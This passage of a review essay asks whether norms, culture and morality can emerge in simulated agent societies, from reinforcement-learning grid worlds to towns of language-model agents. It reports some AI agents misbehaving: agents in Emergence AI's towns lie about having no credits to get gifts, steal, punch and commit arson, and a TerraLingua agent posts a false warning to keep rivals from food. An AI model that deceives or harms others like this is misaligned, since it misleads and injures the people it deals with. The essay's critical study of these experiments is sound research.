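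In both social dilemmas tested, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding and coordinated their efforts, and each agent earned more on average. Some groups nevertheless settled on a norm that was worse for them than an available alternative, such as enforcing the planting of a colour that none of them preferred. This is to be expected from Boyd and Richerson's argument, because a bandwagon strengthens whatever disapproval comes first, and early disapproval was partly accidental.

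So the rule itself emerged here, unlike in the berry experiment. The designers still supplied the beam, the shared understanding that a zap is a sanction, the public record, the classifier and the motive to punish as the group does. The motive is the most important of these because it again makes enforcement worthwhile for the enforcer. An agent that zaps an offender receives reward that the designers attached to conformity.

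In a sealed world, that motive would have to evolve or be learned, and punishing would have to bring some benefit of its own. The Icelandic example suggests one, since citizens could take an outlaw's property without fear of reprisal. Similarly, in the grid world of Bejjani and colleagues (2025), which also uses no language models, an agent that kills another can eat what it was carrying. If agents there could remember who had attacked a neighbour at the water's edge, they could punish the attacker and get a meal. But killing any other agent there could also get them a meal, so the difficulty would be to explain why agents spare those who have done nothing wrong.

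## How agents pass on behaviour, beliefs and theories

A rule that agents enforce among themselves will disappear when they die unless newcomers learn it. The same is true of a skill. If an older agent walks inland, turns over a log and eats what it finds there, a young agent can learn to do the same only if it pays attention, remembers what it saw after the older one has gone, and copies it accurately enough. If agents get each step of a ten-step routine right 95% of the time, the whole routine has about a 60% chance of surviving one copy and about an 8% chance of surviving five copies in a row.

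Agents also need a reason to copy. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* argues that reinforcement learning cannot teach an agent to copy if the agent sees everything relevant to its reward and learns about each situation separately, unless the other agent's behaviour itself affects the reward. Such an agent learns nothing new by watching others. A designer who wants culture therefore has to hide something useful, such as where the food is, and make sure that some agents find it.

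### Early models of artificial memes

Early models avoided most of these difficulties because their designers programmed the copying in. In Meme and Variations (Gabora, 1995), 100 agents live on a 10-by-10 grid, and their memes are mating displays. In each display, each of six body parts stays still, moves up or moves down, which makes 3⁶ = 729 possible displays. On every turn, an agent either varies its own display or looks at its neighbours' displays, and it adopts a new one only if it scores higher than its current one. Gabora wrote the scoring formula, which favours movement, a still head and paired limbs that move in opposite directions. Eight displays get the top score.

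In Gabora's simulation, all the agents started motionless. Variety grew as they invented displays and copied each other's, then shrank once one agent found one of the best eight and the others copied it. The average score was highest when agents invented about twice as often as they imitated. The best single display kept improving with more invention, since an agent that already has the best display gains nothing by copying. Imitation also reduced variety. The agents ended up with one or two displays between them when they invented a quarter of the time, and seven or eight when they invented three quarters of the time. The best displays stayed the same throughout, and Gabora suspected that variety would matter more in a changing world.

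Memes can also represent agents' beliefs about their environment, as in *An Open Mind is not an Empty Mind* (Hales, 1998). *Selfish Memes & Selfless Agents* (Hales, 2002) describes a different simulation, the Swap Shop, in which memes control how much an agent gives away. Its 400 agents cannot move, and each has three memes and up to 9 units of energy. One meme sets how many units the agent shares when it receives four, and another sets how many memes a neighbour must have in common with it to receive a share. The third is a marker with no direct effect, like a badge.

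An agent can copy one meme at a time from a neighbour if the two already share at least one. Agents with full energy never change their memes, and agents with no energy cannot pass theirs on. Hales compared this with a "genetic" version, in which an agent that runs out of energy copies all the memes of the neighbour with the most energy, with some mutations. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

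| Who can receive food | How memes spread | Agents that share everything (of 400) | Total energy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Copying | 396 | 2,631 |
| Everyone | "Genetic" replacement | 394 | 2,520 |
| A quarter of the agents | Copying | 386 | 2,486 |
| A quarter of the agents | "Genetic" replacement | 316 | 1,854 |

Nearly all the agents in the copying version came to give away everything they received, but only to neighbours with the same three memes. This happened even when only a quarter of the agents received food and no two of these producers were neighbours, so a producer could never get anything back. The producers starved, and because they were always short of energy, they stayed open to new memes. The neighbours they had fed kept passing the habit of sharing back to them.

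The result shows how a meme can spread even though it harms the agents that carry it. It is weaker evidence about values, because the agents do not weigh options. A number in the program sets how much they share, and Hales also decided that well-fed agents would influence hungry ones.

Physical robots make copying errors without anyone programming them to. *On Embodied Memetic Evolution and the Emergence of Behavioural Traditions in Robots* (Winfield and Erbas, 2011) describes small wheeled robots, called e-pucks, that imitated each other's movements. Their sensors were noisy and the robots differed slightly, so the copies varied. Each robot then chose which learned movement to perform, and others could copy it. Robohub's *Evolving robot swarm behaviour suggests forgetting may be important to cultural evolution* explains how a tradition could start even when the robots chose at random. If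 a robot copied a movement poorly and accurate copies of that version happened to follow, the mistake became a new tradition.

Erbas, Bull and Winfield extended this work in *On the Evolution of Behaviours Through Embodied Imitation*, and Robohub reports that the movements seemed to become easier for the robots to learn. A habit can apparently adapt to its learners as well as to the world. But these robots imitated each other only because their designers had programmed them to. Winfield and Blackmore (2021) call them "Copybots" in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, a review of more than ten years of such experiments.

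### Agents that learned to copy

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), DeepMind agents had to learn to copy an expert that they followed through an obstacle course. The course is set in three-dimensional worlds with rough ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. An agent earns 1 point for entering the spheres in the right order and loses 1 point for entering a wrong one. The order changes from one episode to the next, and only the expert, a scripted program, has access to it. The agent can go round the correct circuit in either direction, so a random guess is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, where n is the number of spheres. The probability is one in three with four spheres and one in twelve with five.

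To measure how much an agent learned from the expert, the team compared three scores with the expert's own score, E. The agent played with the expert present throughout (A_full), for the first half only (A_half) and not at all (A_solo). Then

transmission = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0, because its three scores are the same. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores E, E/2 and 0, which gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that follows and then carries on alone gets close to 1.

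The team found five additions to ordinary reinforcement learning that were together sufficient, and removed them one at a time.

| Ingredient | What it does | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Lets the network keep information from earlier steps | The agent scored nothing |
| An expert | Shows a correct route | The agent learned to avoid the spheres altogether |
| Attention training | Has the network predict where the other player is | The agent treated the expert as background noise and scored nothing |
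| Expert dropout | Makes the expert vanish and reappear at random during an episode | The agent followed but could not continue alone |
| Adjustable difficulty | Makes the worlds harder as the agent improves | Scores and transmission were much lower in complex worlds |

In small, flat worlds, agents could learn to copy without the adjustable difficulty, but they copied only for a time. They first blundered about, then learned to follow the expert, then learned to remember the route. After that they worked out the order by testing spheres themselves, and transmission fell back towards zero because they no longer needed to copy. Agents that had never learned from an expert did not discover this method. Those that had learned from one even overtook it, because the expert always went through the middle of a sphere when touching the edge was enough. Agents went on copying only when the worlds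 kept getting harder.

The agents remembered what the expert had shown them well. In one test, the expert was present for 900 steps and absent for the next 8,100. The agents continued to score well for several periods of 900 steps, although no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800. They could also learn from recordings of a human player, but all the recordings were made by one member of the team. Both directions round the circuit earn the same score, so the researchers could check whether the agents had learned their route from the expert. In 1,000 trials, the agents went in the expert's direction on every correct lap they completed.

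The agents also copied mistakes. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, they followed it and kept to it after the expert had left, losing points. They had only trained with near-perfect experts, so they had not learned that an expert could be wrong. Their persistence is therefore weak evidence of loyalty to a tradition. An agent that could recognise a bad route and still preferred it would be better evidence of a value. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest also training agents with unreliable experts, so that they learn whom to trust.

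The expert passed on a route through a landscape. The researchers could not tell whether an agent remembered the path over the ground or the order of the colours. They could have tested this by moving the spheres when the expert vanished. Either way, the agents learned how to pursue a goal they already had. The reward function had given every agent the same goal of seeking out spheres, and no demonstration changed it.

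To pass on a value, one agent would have to change what another pursues for its own sake. None of the designs discussed so far quite allows this. Ackley and Littman's agents pass values only to their offspring, through their genes, and Vinitsky and colleagues built in the wish to conform. A design could let social experience alter part of an inherited evaluation network, so that an agent raised among sharers came to value sharing. If the risk of picking up harmful tastes outweighed the benefit of learning from others, selection would favour agents in which social experience could not alter that part of the network.

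A sealed world also has to produce its own experts. Agents without an expert learned to stay away from the spheres, so a population of them would have had no route to pass on. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose letting each generation learn from the one before, which could gradually replace the scripted experts. The first generation would still need something to get it started.

### Structure that nobody designed

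In iterated learning, each learner learns from a previous one, and what they pass on can become more orderly without anyone trying to improve it. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory* (2008), Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith demonstrated this with people learning an artificial language. The language had names for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The first participant studied random names for about half of the pictures and then named all 27. Some of those answers became the next participant's lessons, and so on for ten generations. The participants did not know that anyone would learn from their answers.

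In the first experiment, the languages became much easier to learn, mainly because they lost words and people ended up using one name for many pictures. In the second, the researchers removed duplicate names from the lessons, and words came to have one part for the colour, one for the shape and one for the movement. A participant could then correctly name a picture that had not been in the lessons. These participants already spoke a human language, so they may have expected words to have parts. But Kirby had earlier found similar structure in simulations whose learners had no prior language.

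The limited lessons explain this. A name that has to be memorised separately disappears if it is missing from one person's lessons, but a pattern can survive because learners can reconstruct it from other examples. Moral rules could face the same pressure. A young agent sees only a few of the situations in which its elders spare or attack somebody. A list of separate cases would be hard to pass on, but a rule such as "leave anyone alone who is drinking" would survive and would also cover situations that no teacher had shown. Limited teaching might therefore help to produce a moral code, which has to apply to new cases. This is a conjecture, because the experiments were about names for pictures.

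Iterated learning can also erase whatever the first teacher believed. In a mathematical version by Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish (2007), each learner starts with a prior, p(h), the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any data d. After seeing the data, it adopts a hypothesis with probability

p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d)

and produces data for the next learner. If teachers hold each hypothesis with probability p(h), then so do their pupils, because

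Σ p(h|d) p(d) = p(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. So the chain stays at the prior once it gets there, and under fairly general conditions it gets there from any starting point.

Suppose learners assign a prior probability of 0.7 to the rule "share finds" and 0.3 to "finders keep". Each learner sees one act, which matches its teacher's rule nine times out of ten. If the first teacher follows "finders keep", the probability of adopting sharing is 0.28 for the first pupil, 0.65 for the fifth and very close to 0.7 for the tenth. The finches' songs converged in a similar way. An investigator who suspects that a lasting rule reflects only the agents' networks could start several chains of learners with opposite rules and check whether they converge.

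### How many learners a skill needs

The chains above have one learner in each generation. In 2004, Henrich published a model of what happens to a difficult skill in larger groups. All N learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, and the typical shortfall is α. But the results vary by an amount β, and a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake. A larger group is more likely to contain such a learner, and the next generation can copy that one. On average,

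mean skill change = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where ε is a constant of about 0.577 and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens at

N = e^(α/β − ε)

If α is 7 and β is 1, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. A group of 300 loses 0.72 units of skill per generation, and a group of 1,200 gains 0.67. The threshold is very sensitive to difficulty, rising to about 1,670 learners if α is 8.

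Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The islanders later stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and by the time Europeans arrived they had a simpler toolkit than people on the mainland. Henrich argued that their population had become too small to maintain some complex skills. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that differences in environment explain hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population size does. Krist Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the assumption that people copy the best model in the whole population, since children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents (*Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*, 2016). Henrich and several colleagues defended the theory the same year. Some comparisons of real societies, such as one of fishing tools in Oceania, have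 found larger toolkits in larger populations, so the dispute is about how general the effect is.

For a simulation, the criticism of how the model treats copying matters more than the Tasmanian case. The grid world of Bejjani and colleagues can hold 60,000 agents, far above the threshold in the example, but if agents could copy only the few neighbours they see, the total would be a poor guide to how much skill they could keep. The copying model also requires everyone to recognise who is most skilled. Agents can recognise a good forager by its full store. It is much less clear what would make one agent's norm about strangers better than another's, or how a learner could tell, so a large population would not necessarily improve its morality as it improved its tools.

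### Languages that agents invent

A population could maintain all of this without being able to describe it. To have theories, agents would need a language to state them in, and in a sealed world they would have to invent it. Most research on such languages uses versions of a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker sees an object, such as a red square, and sends a string of symbols that have no meaning at first. Both players get a reward if a listener then picks the object out of several. When a string happens to lead to the red square a few times, reinforcement learning makes both players more likely to use it that way again, and it gradually becomes a name for the red square.

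*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) summarises DeepMind's work on larger populations, populations whose members differ, and agents that communicate while moving around small worlds. Simple biases modelled on human ones helped agents in these worlds start communicating. Such a bias might make agents tend to react to what they hear. This would be a condition rather than content, because it does not tell them what to say, but it is another thing evolution would have to supply if designers did not.

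Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2020 that agents trained with a large enough variety of objects could use their invented languages to communicate about combinations they had never met. Surprisingly, agents whose languages had words with regular parts were no better at this. New agents learned those languages more easily, however, which fits the results on iterated learning. A regular language may therefore depend on a steady supply of newcomers, as Nicaraguan Sign Language did.

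Other results show that success in the game is not enough to establish that agents share concepts, and make it doubtful that their messages mean what an observer would suppose. In 2018, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni showed that agents trained on photographs could also play the game successfully with images of random noise. Their messages seemed to encode low-level features of the images, so an observer who had matched messages to dogs and cars would have misread them. In 2019, Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents may use their longest messages for the most common objects, the reverse of human practice, because nothing penalised long messages. In 2024, Rotem Ben Zion and colleagues proved that in a game of picking out the right object, a language can be optimal even though its messages have no consistent meaning.

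A larger problem is that these languages could not express a moral argument. An agent that names a red square doesn't need to talk about the past, what would have happened otherwise or why something is so, and none of these games gives it a reason to develop words for these things. Agents that leave records for later generations would have more use for such words. Language-model agents do leave artefacts for one another, but they write in human languages. To develop such words in a world without human culture, agents would need to face problems that they could solve only by discussing things they could not point to.

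### Habits and theories

In the simulation by Köster and colleagues, agents avoided a poisonous berry out of habit, because eating it had brought punishment. An agent with a theory would believe that the berry itself does harm later on. It could warn a newcomer and explain why, and another agent could object that it had eaten two without ill effects. If the berry stopped being poisonous, agents with only the habit would keep the taboo for as long as they punished each other, whereas agents with the theory would at least have grounds for dropping it.

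The physicist David Deutsch thinks that human culture depends on the ability to work out the ideas behind other people's behaviour. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people recreate memes in their own minds rather than copying them from each other. Others can observe only what a person says and does, which always fits many different ideas. For example, an old agent that leaves half its meal beside a sleeping neighbour might be feeding a relative, repaying a gift, helping the sick or storing food in its usual place. A learner that wants the idea behind the behaviour has to guess, and then look for reasons to reject the guess. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch calls this conjecture and criticism. The learner may then express the meme in behaviour that looks quite different, as students can explain a lecture in their own words.

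Deutsch accepts that other animals pass on behaviour. He thinks apes can do it by recognising familiar movements and stringing them together, without knowing what the movements are for. On his view, human creativity first spread because it let people acquire existing memes faithfully, and for most of prehistory they hardly used it to improve anything. He also describes memes that survive by disabling their holders' ability to criticise them. A rule telling agents to punish anyone who questioned it would be an example, and might last as well as any metanorm.

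If he is right, agents with no creative capacity could still copy routes, displays and habits of punishment, but they could not acquire an explanation, even from a teacher that had one. They could share rules, and might extend them to new cases through whatever resemblance their networks detected. They would not have a reasoned code, because they could not ask what a rule was for and conclude that it did not apply.

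Deutsch may draw the line too sharply. The DeepMind agents never see the correct order of the spheres. They infer it from an expert's movements and keep using it, which looks like a simple guess about something hidden. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further and infers what a demonstrator wants. Deutsch could answer that in both cases the design or training set the range of possible guesses. A DeepMind agent can work out which order the expert is following, but it cannot suppose that the expert is looking for a lost child. His argument requires agents that can create new kinds of explanation, and he does not give a method for building them.

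Deutsch suggests judging an apparently creative program by asking whether the program or its programmer created the knowledge in what it says. This is hard to answer for a system trained on human writing, because almost any explanation it gives may have a source in that writing. If agents in a sealed world explained to each other, in a language of their own, why a taboo no longer served its purpose, there would be far fewer possible human sources for the explanation.

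## What societies of language-model agents can and cannot show

Unlike simpler agents, language-model agents can state a rule, give reasons for it and argue that it should change. But they learned to do this from human writing, so a society of them is not free of human culture.

Societies of language-model agents get most of the press coverage, which can make them sound more isolated from human culture than they are. In the Euronews article *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, Desmarais reported that an American company, Emergence AI, had run five such worlds to see how agents behave "without any human interference". People may not have interfered during the runs, but they had already supplied the agents' language, professions and first laws.

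### Five towns under the same rules

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which the company ran for 15 days. One town ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and one on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four models. Everything else was the same at the start, including the map, the professions and the rules. Agents steadily lost energy and died if it ran out. They bought more with credits, which they earned by presenting their achievements and winning the other agents' votes. They could also steal credits, punch each other and set fire to buildings.

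*Emergence World*, the company's technical paper (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the agents' instructions. These described violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the arson tool's description called arson "an extreme criminal act". Each town also began with a five-article constitution that required agents to vote, declared stagnation a breach of the social contract, and allowed amendments that 70% of the agents supported.

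| Town | Crimes | Survivors (of 10) | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | Moderate, with some dissent |
| Grok | 183 | 0, after about four days | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | None |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | The most votes, with about 55% in favour |

These figures come from a company describing its own platform. It ran each version several times and says the general pattern held, but published figures for only one run per town. The technical paper's count by individual agent also gives 237 violations for the mixed town, while the company's report gives 352. The large differences between towns are therefore more believable than the exact numbers.

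A low crime count can also be misleading. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and then died because they did not do what they needed to survive. The Claude agents committed none, but they lied about being poor more often than the agents of any other town. Akkil and colleagues compared messages with the credit records and confirmed 18 such lies. Typically, an agent that still had credits told others that it had none and would shut down unless they sent it one. One lie told to five neighbours counts as five, so there were only a handful of separate episodes. It is also unclear whether these lies broke a rule, because the technical paper lists deception among the prohibited acts in one place but elsewhere treats it as breaking no explicit rule.

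The agents in the Claude town passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public claims be testable, and by the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution. But the tax and the testability requirement could both have been predicted from the town's design. Flora, the agent that proposed the tax, had instructions to push for taxes and for an economy that "should punish inaction", and the constitution already required verifiable proof for any claim of progress to be recognised.

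The instructions also encouraged conflict. Anchor, the town's "conflict mediator", had instructions to create conflict and to use physical confrontation among other methods. All agents had a need for influence, which they could satisfy by writing blogs or punching and intimidating each other. The agents also kept taking in human culture after the start, because they could search the internet and read live news.

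### What the model explains, and what company explains

The four single-model towns had the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain why they turned out so differently. Most of the difference seems to come from training, because the Grok agents were punching each other within hours, on the same simulated day that the Claude agents were passing laws. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to evolve distinct personalities, but that seems unlikely to explain differences that appeared so early. The towns cannot show which part of training was responsible, because the models differ in size, in the text they learned from and in the feedback people gave them.

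Similar training may also explain why the Claude agents agreed so often. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) criticises the tendency of language-model agents to behave like an "average persona". Ten copies of one model could vote the same way because they started out alike, without any of them persuading the others.

Emergence AI claims that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, and calls this "normative drift". The claim rests largely on Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town. Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora, an agent running on Gemini, burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none.

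Kade did behave differently around different agents, but it retaliated only against one that had wronged it. This looks more like punishing an arsonist than accepting theft as normal. Human stories are also full of victims who take revenge, so Kade need not have learned the idea from its neighbours.

Grok's conduct changed more. Its agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues think that better-behaved neighbours may have restrained them. However, Grok controlled all ten professions in its own town and only three in the mixed town, where Gemini controlled Anchor and Flora. A fairer comparison would use the same three professions in both towns. Averages over so few agents are also unreliable. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, two committed 216 of the town's 237 violations and the third committed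 three.

Emergence AI reports that crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of the agents died, so the change may not show that they had developed restraint. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese press report, recounts how the residents voted to expel Flora and Mira, the two worst offenders, with Mira casting the deciding vote in favour. This was a collective sanction for harming others, so it is closer to norm enforcement than Kade's revenge was. But the designers had supplied the procedure, and the agents knew about exile from human writing.

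### Professions, farewells and religions

Project Sid, which the company Altera published in 2024, placed language-model agents in the video game *Minecraft*. Huxiu describes 20-minute runs in which 30 agents all had the same instruction, to survive and build a village together. They divided the work among themselves, and the researchers identified 15 occupations, including farmer, miner and guard. When the researchers removed the component that let agents infer each other's goals, the agents kept switching jobs and their work became more alike, so the division of labour depended on interaction.

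The roles that agents took on depended on what their models had already learned from human text. Agents became scouts and strategists when the village was given a military goal, and curators when it was given an artistic one. Any model trained on human text learns that armies use scouts and museums use curators.

Other runs had up to 1,000 agents. Fanatical Futurist (2024) reports that the agents voted on tax reforms and created and spread a religion, but they only spread it. The religion was Pastafarianism, a parody that people invented in 2005, and the researchers had assigned some agents to preach it. We can learn from the experiment about how a meme travels through a population, but hardly anything about where religions come from.

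Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes TerraLingua, a grid world in which agents gather energy, grow old and die. They can leave written notes that outlast them, so newcomers can build on what earlier agents learned, as cumulative culture requires. Some notes gave directions through the world, while others served their writers' interests. One agent posted a false warning to keep competitors away from food. Another ordered everyone to report to a particular square, and other agents responded with a "Freedom Manifesto".

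Many of TerraLingua's agents also left farewells, such as "Final breath: The journey was short. Farewell." Some gave away energy shortly before they died. These agents know that they will die, and human writing contains many last words and bequests for them to imitate, whereas the self-sacrificing old agents of *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* had no human examples to follow. A dying agent also loses little by giving away energy that it has no time to use, so the gift is weak evidence that it values the recipient's survival.

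Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which have drafted manifestos and invented belief systems there. The best known of these belief systems is a religion called Crustafarianism. The agents belong to people, who can tell them what to post. Without a record of those instructions, an observer cannot tell how much of the religion the agents produced unprompted. Even an unprompted agent could draw on the human scripture in its training data. According to Cognizant, few ideas on such platforms last long enough to shape later behaviour, so Moltbook is unlikely to contain a tradition.

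### Moral types assigned by prompt

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers to find out which kind of morality survives best. The agents collect plants, hunt animals, share food, rob each other and have children. Hunting brings in more food than gathering but is dangerous, and agents succeed more often when they hunt together. A prompt gives each agent one of four moral types:

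- **Selfish** agents care only about themselves.
- **Kin-focused** agents also care about their relatives.
- **Reciprocal** agents care about anyone who shows similar concern for others.
- **Universal** agents care about everyone, including the selfish.

In 20 runs across four settings, the reciprocal and universal types survived most reliably and the selfish type did badly. Which type won depended partly on how much effort it took agents to judge each other's morality. This is plausible because a reciprocal agent, unlike a universal one, has to find out who deserves its help.

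But the agents could not develop a morality, because each one's type was fixed from birth. Children inherited their parent's type without mutation or learning from others, and each agent checked whether its plan fitted its type before acting. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents were following instructions, and treat only the competition between types as emergent. So the experiment tests which of four human ideas of morality spreads best when all four are supplied in advance.

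Even that result depends on how the prompts define the types. Zhou and colleagues define selfish agents as ones that reproduce but do not look after their offspring. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent, so the children of selfish agents are at a disadvantage. An agent that cared only about leaving descendants would feed its children, as Hamilton's rule predicts. A model told to be selfish may also imitate the way people usually write selfish characters, and miss chances to cooperate that would have benefited it. The selfish type's failure is therefore weaker evidence against selfishness than it first appears.

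### A convention that the agents settled among themselves

The best evidence that something can arise through interaction comes from a much simpler setting than a town. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game. The program repeatedly pairs agents at random, and each picks a name from the same short list. Both gain points if they pick the same name and lose points if they don't. Each agent can consult a record of past games, but nobody tells it what the population prefers.

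Populations still settle on a single name. Suppose 14 of 24 agents favour F and 10 favour J. An agent that picks F will match 13 of its 23 possible partners (57%), while one that picks J will match only 9 (39%). Agents that respond to their own results therefore tend to switch to F, which makes F an even better choice for the rest. An accidental majority can grow this way until everyone agrees.

Letters are not neutral to a language model, however. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they favoured A from the start and the population adopted it. The outcomes with just two names were mixed:

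| Names available | Winner | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 of 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 of 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 of 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 of 40 |

The F and J runs are the most interesting because they split 24 to 16, and a fair coin would quite often give a split that uneven. The agents agreed on a name within each run, but not on the same name in every run. With Q and M, 40 separate populations all settled on M, although nothing in the game made M better. Flint Ashery and his colleagues also found that strong collective preferences can develop when agents show none individually, so testing each agent alone beforehand would not reveal everything that training contributes to the outcome. In further experiments, a committed minority that kept using a different name could win over the rest.

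Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The naming game makes agents keep the last name they matched on, which makes agreement almost inevitable. The models may also recognise the game from their training text and reproduce its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept that such leakage could spoil some experiments, but maintain that populations of language models can still organise themselves.

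Both sides may be partly right. If the model recognised the game, it could recall that the aim is to match its partner, which could explain why the agents converge. Recall could not explain why they converge on F in some runs and J in others, so that difference has to come from what happened during the run. But the result is a convention about a letter. No agent gives anything up to keep it or punishes another for breaking it, because the program applies the penalties.

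### When agents can guess the experiment

The worry that models recognise the experiment applies far beyond the naming game. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review that Huxiu reported as covering 576 simulations, models often guessed the purpose of the study. The September 2026 version covers 350 papers and confirms the press figures. Six recent models, given the original instructions and asked what each study was about, identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. They also judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the behaviour being tested for.

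The second figure is less reliable, because the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers and sometimes mistook a harmless personality description for steering. A model that can guess an experiment's purpose when asked may also not do so unprompted. The reviewers therefore rebuilt five experiments without the hints to see whether the results changed.

One study tested a theory about friends and enemies, which predicts, for example, that the enemy of my enemy becomes my friend. In the original design, agents learned from the program who liked whom, then stated whether their opinion of each agent would be positive or negative. About 61% of the groups of three ended up fitting the theory, and agents often named it in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation instead, the figure fell to 34%.

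In another experiment, on fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. With that instruction, 56% of the agents came to believe the false story, compared with 33% without it. Two more results also weakened or disappeared, but the fifth, on how friendships form in a growing network, did not. The reviewers chose these five studies partly because they had visible flaws and published code, so the failures can't be used to estimate how many of the 576 studies are wrong.

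The risks vary with the kind of study. Among the studies of norms, institutions and culture that the reviewers could assess, at least half of the models recognised the study's purpose in 60%, and the prompts appeared to steer the agents in 40%. For open-ended societies, the category nearest to Emergence AI's towns, the figures were 12.5% and 62.5%. There were only ten such studies, so these percentages are rough, but they fit what happened with Flora's tax. In a town with no single hypothesis to guess, the instructions are the more likely source of the result.

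Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, found that many studies rely on whether their agents seem believable. This is an especially poor test for the origins of morality, because a model that has merely absorbed human morality will be more believable than one that has developed something of its own. The review mainly criticises claims that simulated societies behave like human ones. A simulation used only to study what a group of machines does need not resemble human life, but researchers still need to establish whether the behaviour came from the prompt.

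### Separating recall from emergence

Researchers could test whether agents develop a norm through interaction or take it from their training text by using a question that the text doesn't answer. For example, agents in an invented town could have to decide whether anyone may eat before touching a blue stone, with no hint of what to think. Researchers could first check which answer a single agent prefers, then see whether the answer varies across many populations. For the result to be closer to a norm than what the naming game produces, agents would also need a way to penalise each other that leaves the penaliser worse off.

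Another approach is to change the model and keep everything else the same, as Emergence AI did. This is much more informative when researchers run each version enough times to compare variation within a model with variation between models.

| Pattern in the results | Most likely source of the rule |
|---|---|
| The same rule in every run, whichever model controls the agents | The design of the world, or human ideas common to all the models |
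| The same rule in every run with one model, another rule with a different model | Training |
| Different rules in different runs with the same model | Events and interaction during the run |

The last pattern does not rule out human influence altogether. Training may still limit the options, as the list of names did in the naming game. For example, a population might settle on equal shares in one run and "first come, first served" in another, though both are familiar human rules.

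The third approach is to restrict the models' training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM-7B. A model whose training text ended in 1950 could not have learned about Axelrod's norms game or recognised any other experiment devised later. The paper's own reproductions did not use these models.

Training a model only on old text would solve only part of the problem, because a model that had read nothing written since 1950 would still know the Ten Commandments and many stories about thieves. Deleting every passage about right and wrong would not be enough either, because words such as "steal" and "owe" would remain. If researchers removed those words too, the agents might have to invent their own, and researchers would lose much of the fluency that made language models attractive for these experiments.

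## Testing whether a moral code has emerged

An investigator who finds rules in a population of agents still has to decide whether they amount to a moral code. One option is to compare the agents with people. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) propose a "moral Turing test", which a machine passes if people dealing with it cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human's. They had in mind robots that work among people, and deliberately set aside whether the machine's morality is real or simulated. A language-model agent could pass this test by repeating what it has read. Agents with the morals of Darwin's hive-bees would fail it, even if they kept their rules when doing so badly harmed them. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make a series of decisions, is not much help with a world without human culture either, because it draws on human moral psychology.

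A more useful test is to change the agents' world so that a moral code and self-interest would lead to different behaviour. The table lists such a change for each of the four claims, from unwritten preferences to a reasoned code.

| Claim | What to change | What to measure | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten preferences | Raise the price of what agents pursue and block their usual route to it | Food given up, and new routes found | Agents stop at the first small cost, or keep trying the blocked route |
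| Regard for others | Add agents that can neither repay nor retaliate | Help and harm, compared with how agents treat useful neighbours | Good treatment stops once agents can tell that a neighbour is powerless |
| Shared rules | Let one agent wrong another in front of an uninvolved third | Whether the third agent pays to punish the offender | Only victims hit back, or bystanders attack anyone nearby |
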